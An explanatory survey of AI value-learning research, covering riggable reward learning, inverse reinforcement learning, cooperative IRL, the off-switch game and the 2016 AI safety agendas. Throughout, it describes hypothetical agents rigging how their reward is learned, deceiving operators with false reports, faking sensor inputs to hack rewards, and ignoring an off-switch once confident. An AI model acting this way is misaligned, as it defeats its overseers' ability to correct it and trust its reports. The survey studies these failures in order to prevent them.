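In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues described the problem more generally. In their example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine 1, because banking is easier to do well at. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what it already knows about its parents.

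If a child's parents are sure to agree on its career, there is a fact about the right career, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's actions just uncover it. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. This learning is "riggable", meaning that the agent's choices change the reward function it can expect to learn.

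In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Choosing one parent over the other doesn't make banking more likely, so the learning is "unriggable", which is Armstrong's averaging property again. But the first answer settles the matter, so when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask first determines the outcome.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally its goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule so that its goal is for the other side to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

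An agent with a riggable learning process may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. Asking her is then worse whichever career is right, but the child still does it, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it gets by asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any riggable process, there is some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy is certain to give up reward according to every one of them.

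Their solution is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. In their example, an agent is told to maximize a reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the agent must maximize whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it must maximize the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering.

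*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* compared ordinary and counterfactual learners on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual learner assumed that the right career was whichever one the mother would name, and the experiment treated that assumption as true.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary learner: expected score by its own rule | Ordinary learner: true reward | Counterfactual learner: true reward |
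|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the middle row, it avoids both parents and takes the money, like the agent that avoids hearing "cake". In the bottom row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and gets the career wrong whenever the parents disagree.

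This world is tiny, and the researchers stipulated the true answer. The experiment shows that the failures follow from the learning rules, but not how often a large trained system would have them. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent", so the method still needs a lot of the hand-written specification it was meant to avoid.

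### What the learned values refer to

Defining "parent" is hard partly because the agent has to find parents in its own model of the world. Dewey's utility functions score histories, which are records of what the agent did and saw, and a record can look fine even when the world is in a bad state. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from that model. If an agent covers its camera with a picture of a clean floor, the floor in its model is still dirty, so it gains no utility from the picture.

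Soares gives an example of why this difference matters when a system learns from people. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saves to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they observe in the second case, but hardly anyone would prefer it if they knew what had happened. A system that learns preferences over observations therefore learns the wrong thing.

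Hibbard's method requires the designer to describe in advance what to look for in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. He acknowledged that these descriptions are assumptions about the environment and that the method won't work in every environment, but he thought it should work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. Everitt and Hutter were less hopeful about agents, such as neural networks, whose internal representations their designers can't read.

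Soares's second open problem, ontology identification, arises when a system's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond. Working from atomic physics, they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. Later the system discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. All outcomes are now equally worthless under the system's best theory, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that the theory is wrong and fundamental carbon atoms exist.

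A person would see at once that by carbon the programmers meant atoms whose nuclei have six protons. Soares suggested that a system might work out again what its old labels referred to whenever its model improves, but he thought formalizing this would take new ideas. The problem is presumably harder for "person" or "happy" than for diamond, and it affects learned and hand-written objectives alike.

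His third problem, unforeseen inductions, is the mistake in the tank anecdote. Soares wanted a value learner to identify the features its examples give little information about and ask the operators about those. But there are many such features. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second asking about elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking things need brains.

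A system with a good model of people could guess which questions matter. Soares considered designs that infer their operators' preferences from such a model, but these have an incentive to make people easier to please, as Hibbard's 2001 design did. Designers can't forbid the system to affect its operators, because every question it asks affects them a little.

Another problem is deciding which utility functions belong in Dewey's pool of candidates. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that nobody had a satisfactory definition of human values and that the standard concept of preference was inadequate. He proposed defining values by how the brain represents them. Dewey's formula also assumes that one of the candidate functions is right and stays right. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the best arguments for maximizing expected utility also assume an agent with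 stable values. They find that agents who refine their values can do better than naive maximizers, both individually and as a group. This objection goes deeper than those about evidence because it questions maximization itself, which Dewey and most of his successors kept.

### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought value learning to many more readers than these papers did. Bostrom surveyed ways to give an AI its values, and judged that writing them out explicitly might work for limited aims but not for the full range of human values. He thought artificial evolution might produce a design that passed the formal test without doing what anyone intended, and that reinforcement learning tended towards wireheading as the system became more intelligent. He called value learning potentially promising, but said more research was needed on how to point an AI at the right information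 about human values.

Bostrom also explained the idea with an envelope. Somebody writes down a set of values, seals them in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the envelope describes. The AI can't read it yet, but it can guess what it says from what it knows about people and improve its guesses as it learns more. Its goal never changes, so it has no old goal to defend against a new one.

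The sealed envelope is the easy case in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, because the values were fixed before the AI could affect them. In practice, an AI would have to learn from people who are still deciding what they value and whom it can influence.

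## Inverse reinforcement learning: working out a reward from behaviour

Dewey's value learner needs a rule that connects evidence to utility functions, and he left the designer to supply it. Inverse reinforcement learning can provide such a rule by treating people's behaviour as the evidence and looking for a reward function that would explain it. The method is older than Dewey's paper and did not come from concern about superintelligence.

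### A question about bees and horses

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked the reverse question of what reward an animal or person is maximizing, given how they already behave. His references include studies of foraging bees, of the point at which horses switch from a trot to a gallop, and of firms' demand for labour. A bee may trade nectar off against distance and danger, but a biologist can't look up how much weight the bee gives each one.

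Control engineers had already worked on a related problem. A short history of the field from McGill University (2024) lists a 1994 result for linear systems with quadratic costs. It credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the first version for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Call the observed action in every state action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

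(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under a person's usual action and under another action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number below 1, is the discount factor for later rewards. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she keeps taking her usual action. So the condition requires that the states her usual action leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action would lead to.

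Suppose a flat has a kitchen and a living room, and its owner, who can walk to either at any time, always chooses the kitchen. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(living room). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, −5 and −6, or 0 and 0. In every problem of this kind, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding rules for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they favoured rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the margin rule gives the kitchen 1 and the living room −1, although the owner may not dislike her living room. These rules let a computer find an answer efficiently, but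 nothing in the behaviour supports them. Ng and Russell tried the method on simple problems, including a small grid and a car too weak to drive straight up a hill.

### Two minutes of driving

Engineers often adjusted a robot's reward function by hand until the robot behaved properly. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered this a serious barrier to using reinforcement learning. They could both drive, but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They suggested in a footnote that the true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to compute from a car's position.

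They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures one feature of the state s, and each w is an unknown weight. A policy's total reward then depends only on how much of each feature the policy produces over time. A machine that spends as much time in each lane as the expert and has as many collisions gets the same reward, whatever the weights are.

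The algorithm first chooses weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy to do well on those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the process. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds and that the result performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, though they say that the algorithm may never find that function.

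On a 128-by-128 grid, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than methods that copied the expert's actions directly. Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator, in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned to imitate all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the style that aimed at other cars.

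In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, hitting any cars in his way. The fitted reward function gives collisions a weight of +0.009, a small reward, although the driver didn't care about them. This does no harm if the aim is to copy his driving, but a machine that treated the weights as his wishes and pursued them on an emptier road would have a slight reason to look for cars to hit.

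People still wrote the list of features by hand. The simulator's 15 features covered the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, so the reward function could not have included pedestrians.

### Noisily rational people

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and named suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) dropped that assumption. Their Bayesian version starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it with every action, so a mistake counts as weak evidence against the true reward instead of ruling it out. They tested it on randomly generated problems and an adventure game.

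Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied a similar idea to whole routes. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the routes drivers take, such as time spent on motorways. The maximum-entropy method selects the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match, and under it a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from drivers on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. It could then recommend routes and predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. However, route choice reflects only a narrow part of what people value.

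Both methods treat people as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". For a single choice, the model is

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

The sum runs over all the available options b. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At a beta of 0 she chooses at random, and as beta rises she makes fewer mistakes, especially serious ones. If beta is negative, she tends to pick the worse option.

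Suppose a household robot sees its owner choose salad over cake 73% of the time.

| Beta | Reward of salad minus reward of cake | What she would rather have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Salad, by a clear margin |
| 10 | 0.1 | Salad, but only just |
| −1 | −1 | Cake |

All three rows predict 73%. Watching more lunches gives the robot a better estimate of the percentage but doesn't help it choose a row, because the percentage depends only on beta multiplied by the difference in reward.

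Confusing the top two rows is harmless if the robot only has to decide between salad and cake, but not if it has to trade lunch off against something else. Suppose the owner also cycles to work 73% of the time and drives otherwise. If she thinks hard about lunch, with a beta of 10, and barely thinks about transport, with a beta of 1, then her preference for cycling over driving is ten times as strong as her preference for salad over cake. A robot that uses the same beta for both will treat the two preferences as equally strong.

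People do sometimes behave this way, so negative values can't be ruled out for convenience. Sotala describes a psychological test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A robot that assumed the children were good at getting what they want would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

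### A perfect record of behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this difficulty would remain however much data or computing power improved. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and Christiano thought it was wide open.

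The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so no other predictor can improve on it. A machine that acts on the table does what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine has to identify which parts of the table are mistakes. It can infer values by treating every mistake as random noise, but people's mistakes follow patterns, and it will count any pattern that the noise can't explain as part of the person's values.

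Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed policy is π = p(R), and the machine has to recover R from π.

Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner will produce the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Someone who always orders salad might like salad and choose well, like cake and always choose the worst option, or care about neither and order salad out of habit. Without some assumption about the planner, a machine can't rule out a reward function under which its chosen plan loses at least half as much as the worst possible plan would.

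Armstrong and Mindermann's more original argument is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response to this kind of result, does not help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every pair of planner and reward function that explains the policy must contain roughly enough information to reproduce it. The silly explanations are close to the simplest possible, because once the policy is written down, "likes whatever she does, and chooses well" takes only a few extra instructions. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few more symbols, so the sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

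They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include facts like that. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

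Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the single character "0", but they would have to know that answer first.

The exact opposite of a person's values seems the least worrying of these explanations, because we can rule it out by assuming that people usually get more of what they want than of what they don't. It is much harder to write a general assumption that settles whether a man who says he wants to stop smoking, and then lights a cigarette, is mistaken when he speaks or when he smokes. Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and the machine needs some reason to trust it more than his smoking.

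Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they guess each other's wishes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that observation alone could not have taught them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest finding the smallest set that would let a machine learn the rest from data.

### Better assumptions and other evidence

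Evans and colleagues (2015) put particular biases into the model, so that their method infers both what a person wants and whether he plans only a short way ahead or gives too much weight to immediate rewards. In one of their examples, a person heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Under a noisily rational model, repeated visits imply that he likes doughnuts. Their model can also explain the visits as temptation, particularly if he takes a longer route on other days to avoid the shop.

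This works when the programmers thought of the relevant bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call promising a more flexible approach that starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. The starting point is still an assumption, but a weaker one than assuming noisy rationality throughout.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that a robot can also learn what people want from their surroundings, which people have usually arranged to suit themselves before it arrives. An intact vase in the middle of a busy flat suggests that people have been taking care to walk around it. The cleaning robot whose objective doesn't mention vases could infer from this that it shouldn't break one. It would still need a model of how people's wishes shape the rooms they live in, since an unwashed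 pan in the sink has also been there for a while, though people may not want it there. People can also say which of two results is better, as they did in the 2017 experiment with human comparisons.

### What behaviour can identify

Even if the assumptions about people are right, perfect knowledge of a person's policy in one environment leaves many different reward functions possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) for people whose choices are noisy in the way described above.

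In the same flat, with γ at 0.9, we can add 9 points to the reward for walking from the living room to the kitchen, subtract 10 for walking back, and subtract 1 for each step the owner stays in the kitchen, all without changing her choices. A loss of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so the changes cancel if she goes straight back. If she stays in the kitchen, the losses of 1 per step also add up to 9 in today's terms. No amount of watching her in this flat can therefore show whether the extra points are part of her reward. But if a robot learns the version that includes them and the kitchen door then jams, it gets 9 points every time it tries to walk to the kitchen. Because it never arrives, it never incurs the later losses that would cancel them.

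Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can recover a person's reward function up to a constant by watching her act in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. The constant doesn't affect any choice. This improves on the 2000 result, but it assumes that the form of the noise in her behaviour is known. More environments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because in their setting the planner is unknown.

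AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate on what happens when the assumption about people is wrong. They proved which errors each standard model can tolerate. The noisily rational model tolerates a wrong positive beta, for the same reason that the top two rows of the salad table show the same lunch preference. None of the standard models is generally robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions change the world.

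An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can misread what someone prefers. For example, a woman can choose between a dessert worth 6 to her today and a different one worth 10 tomorrow. She counts tomorrow's rewards at half, so the second is worth 5 to her now and she takes the first. An observer who thinks she weighs both days equally concludes that she likes the first dessert better, and serves it to her even when both are available on the same day. In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

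Some recent algorithms return every reward function compatible with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. This shows the ambiguity more clearly, but a machine that has to act must still choose among them. Computing a reward has also become much simpler under the noisily rational model, where an ordinary classifier can estimate the person's policy and repeated regression can then recover the reward. The assumption that people are noisily rational now looks like a bigger obstacle than the computation.

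### A game between a person and a robot

In all these methods, the person acts and the machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes two faults in this arrangement. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The second is that watching an expert can be a poor way to learn. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

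They therefore described the situation as a two-player game with a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns a hidden parameter θ (theta), which fixes the reward function. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. Both then act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, computed with the true θ. Because they share this reward, the robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it, without a separate reward for either behaviour.

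In one of their examples, the reward depends on paperclips and staples:

R = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.54, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot begins by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot then makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
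|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.08 | 90 paperclips | 48.6 | 49.68 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert acting alone would make two paperclips, because they're worth slightly more. But anyone with a θ above 0.5 would do the same, so the robot's best estimate of θ becomes 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.08 on her own items but gains 1.4 on the robot's. This works even if the robot assumes it is watching an expert, because an expert would make one of each only if she had no preference between them.

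Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same thing in a navigation task on a grid. The expert went straight to the best spot, and the robot learned where that was but little else. A demonstration designed to teach passed through more than one good area and gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the whole reward function. They concluded that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to explain what they want. A robot that takes every action at face value could therefore misread a helpful teacher. If she walks to the cupboard to show it the spare coffee, it might infer that she values being at the cupboard.

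Games in which the players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this game only θ is private, and the paper shows that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a decision problem for a single agent that can't see θ. To act optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Even this smaller problem is difficult at any realistic size.

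The robot is close to Dewey's value learner, with the possible values of θ as its pool of utility functions. The designer still writes that pool and the starting probabilities. Like many of these proposals, the game also assumes one human who knows θ exactly and whose θ never changes. The best pair of policies is defined as if the two players had agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. A real robot and its owner have made no such agreement, so the robot has to guess how her wishes lead to her actions, which brings back the problem of the unknown planner.

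### Russell's safety programme

By 2016 Russell was using inverse reinforcement learning, which he had proposed for studying natural behaviour, to address a problem in AI safety. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people can't interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. It also uses an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

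In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell set out the programme as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its main source of information about them. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to apply the third principle, but the argument for safety depends mostly on the second, the machine's uncertainty.

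Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues illustrated that argument in 2016 with an off-switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it waits, an owner who knows which is true will switch it off in the bad case, and the expected value is 6. So the robot maximizes expected value by leaving the switch alone. A robot certain of its objective would not have this reason to leave the switch alone, which is the problem Yudkowsky had identified in 2001.

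This argument holds only if the owner is fairly reliable. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. If she is any worse, the robot does better by ignoring her. The robot also loses its reason to wait once it becomes confident about what she wants, whether or not it is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2017 work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as showing that a wrong model of the human reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A robot with the wrong idea of how people make mistakes could become that confident just by watching them for long enough.

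*IRL in General Environments*, a proposal for extending the method, points out that typical algorithms assume a world with a finite number of states and often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. In the driving simulator, the program received that record ready-made. A robot with a camera would need some way to distinguish actions, such as reaching for a cup, from accidents, such as slipping on a wet floor.

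## Two research agendas of 2016 that restated the problem for machine learning

By 2016, neural networks had learned to play many Atari games and had beaten a world champion at Go. That year two groups turned the older worries about AI objectives into research topics for people who build such systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, described five problems in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, followed with eight topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two lists aren't independent, because Paul Christiano co-wrote the first paper, and Taylor and colleagues thanked him for seeding many of the ideas in the second.

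### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers, many of whom distrusted the subject of AI safety. Conn (2016), interviewing Amodei for the Future of Life Institute in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers at four White House symposia on AI that summer often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could study accidents without imagining a superintelligence, and they cited Ernest Davis, who had criticized Bostrom's book, among those who found such scenarios imprecise.

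"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The designer may have written the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right, but the designer may be unable to check the system against it often enough. Or the system may learn badly despite a good objective, because it has too little data or experiments recklessly. The paper illustrates all five problems with a robot that cleans offices.

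| Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases, without telling it about vases |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because nobody had time to check | Show an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes and see if it learns nearly as fast |
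| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket | Build toy worlds whose dangers a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never seen one | Train a speech recognizer that can tell when noise or an accent makes it unreliable |

The vase shows why these problems are hard to patch one at a time. Subtracting points for a broken vase would protect the vase, but nobody could list everything else in a building that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing change in general. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing it. The penalty avoids this problem if it instead compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing isn't harmless if the robot is carrying a heavy box.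 Someone also has to decide what counts as change, since a spinning fan could be seen as constant or as always changing.

Learning the objective doesn't prevent reward hacking. A reward that depends on something abstract will probably need a neural network to recognize it, and such networks can give very high scores to inputs that don't deserve them. Amodei and colleagues suggested training the reward function in advance and then freezing it, much as Hibbard had proposed in 2001. This keeps the agent from influencing the reward function, but it also prevents further training from correcting the function's errors.

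### MIRI's eight topics

Taylor and colleagues also addressed machine-learning researchers, but asked them to think about much more capable systems. They considered a solution unsatisfactory if it works only while the system does not know some fact or cannot think of some strategy.

Three of their topics would help people oversee a system: noticing when the training data leave a question open, imitating a person reliably, and producing work that an overseer can judge. Three more would limit the damage from a flawed objective: concepts that exclude strange edge cases, measures of impact, and "mild optimization", which means not pursuing an objective as hard as possible. The last two topics are how to give a system goals about the world rather than its sensor readings, and how to remove its incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

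For the first topic, Taylor and colleagues looked at "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a program keeps every rule that fits the data so far, answers only when those rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. In their version of the tank anecdote, all the Soviet tanks in the training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A program that kept both "type of tank" and "brightness" as possible rules would ask for a label as soon as it saw an American tank in sunshine. The method guarantees a limited number of questions and no critical errors if one of the rules is right. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of rules, so the researchers asked what guarantees are possible for richer ones, such as neural networks.

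Their work on goals about the world uses a sandwich. Suppose people want a system to put food in a room, and they once show it a state of the world, G, in which a sandwich is certainly there. The system should then prefer states similar to G:

U(s) = −(distance between φ(s) and φ(G))

Here φ (phi) reduces a detailed state to a few features. It is hard to choose φ so that a fake sandwich ends up far from G. The system could fake a sandwich by holding a photograph of one in front of the camera and putting a rock of the right weight on the scale. If φ keeps whatever helps predict future observations, this fake fails, because moving the camera would reveal the photograph. But the system could also unplug its sensors and connect itself to a virtual world that always shows a sandwich, and no future observation would reveal that fake.

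Taylor and colleagues suggested also requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still look and find no sandwich, so that moment is far from G. If φ changes slowly, the moment after must be far from G too. They offered this only as an idea worth exploring.

Mild optimization drops the assumption, kept by most earlier proposals, that an AI should maximize its objective. Bostrom had suggested an agent that stops at a good enough result, but an agent told to make 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty might first think of making as many as physically possible, and that plan would be good enough. Jessica Taylor's alternative, "quantilization", starts with a distribution over possible actions, ranks them by their chance of success, and picks at random from the top 1%. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution.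 So if an action drawn from that distribution does 0.001 units of harm on average, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1, whereas a maximizer's has no such limit. The unsolved problem is finding a distribution whose top 1% can do the job and whose average action is still safe.

### How the older problems carried over

Four of the older worries seem to have successors in the two agendas, though not all of them match closely. "Perverse instantiation" is Bostrom's term for meeting a goal in a way its designers would reject, such as wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

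| Older problem | June 2016 agenda | MIRI's agenda | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen inductions | Robustness to distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Close |
| Perverse instantiation | Reward hacking | Goals about the world; concepts that exclude edge cases | Partial |
| The cost of specifying everything | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | Weak |
| Unwanted consequences | Avoiding side effects | Impact measures | Close |

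Taylor and colleagues confirm the top row themselves. They took the name "inductive ambiguity identification" from MIRI's 2014 agenda and said that the technical challenge is the same as in distributional shift, but they set a higher standard. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on new data and detects when it is performing badly, while Taylor and colleagues had in mind one that, after a certain period, makes no significant mistakes.

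Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking as a clever solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. This definition covers perverse instantiation, but they present reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading. Taylor and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for a system that takes control of the mechanism that dispenses its reward and alters it.

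Scalable oversight assumes that the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least consult a person about each case, but that it is impractical to do so often. For example, the real objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, while training has to rely on whether there is visible dirt. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Soares had worried about a different problem, that nobody could say everything that matters. That worry appears in the June agenda under side effects, in the remark that nobody can list every "vase".

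The bottom row is a direct match, and both groups said the problem was unsolved. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that builds a house while trying to have little impact. The system may then keep the owner out, because his moving in would also change the world.

### Christiano's route to human judgments

Taylor and colleagues thought writing a complete objective by hand looked impossibly difficult, and added that specifying a correct process for learning one is hard for the same reasons. Dewey ran into this difficulty with his rule for evidence. One response is to have people judge the system's behavior without first working out everything they value. Christiano had been developing this idea in blog posts since December 2014.

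Christiano's "approval-directed" agent chooses the action that its human overseer would rate highest after thinking it over, whereas a utility maximizer would compare the outcomes of its actions. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote in November 2015, explains the difference with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The case resembles Yudkowsky's example of Fred, but Christiano's overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows.

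A person rating a whole future might have to decide what kind of society should exist in a billion years. Rating an action is much easier, so real people could do it, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and engineers could train a system on their ratings. Christiano thought this turned proposals for controlling AI from "very speculative" into "something we could literally build today".

The ratings still have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If a safe detour always earned 0.995, the agent would take it.

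By May 2016, Christiano was working on how to turn human judgments into rewards for a reinforcement learner, which he called "reward engineering", following Dewey. In one of his examples, an expert stacks blocks so quickly that her tower falls 1% of the time. A clumsier machine that copies her speed will fail every time, and she never shows it how to build slowly. A machine that instead infers her reward from her perfect towers can't tell whether she would prefer a tall tower or a stable one if it can't manage both. She can show it which she prefers by rating the towers it builds.

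But she can rate the machine's work accurately only if she knows enough about it. If she asks for an original picture, the machine can copy an existing painting, and she might have to check every painting there is to catch it. Christiano suggested also training the machine to explain its work, although an honest explanation will sometimes lower its rating. Taylor and colleagues made this problem one of their eight topics, using a plagiarized novel as the example. Christiano still considered direct ratings more promising than inverse reinforcement learning, unless somebody found a better way to represent the inferred reward.

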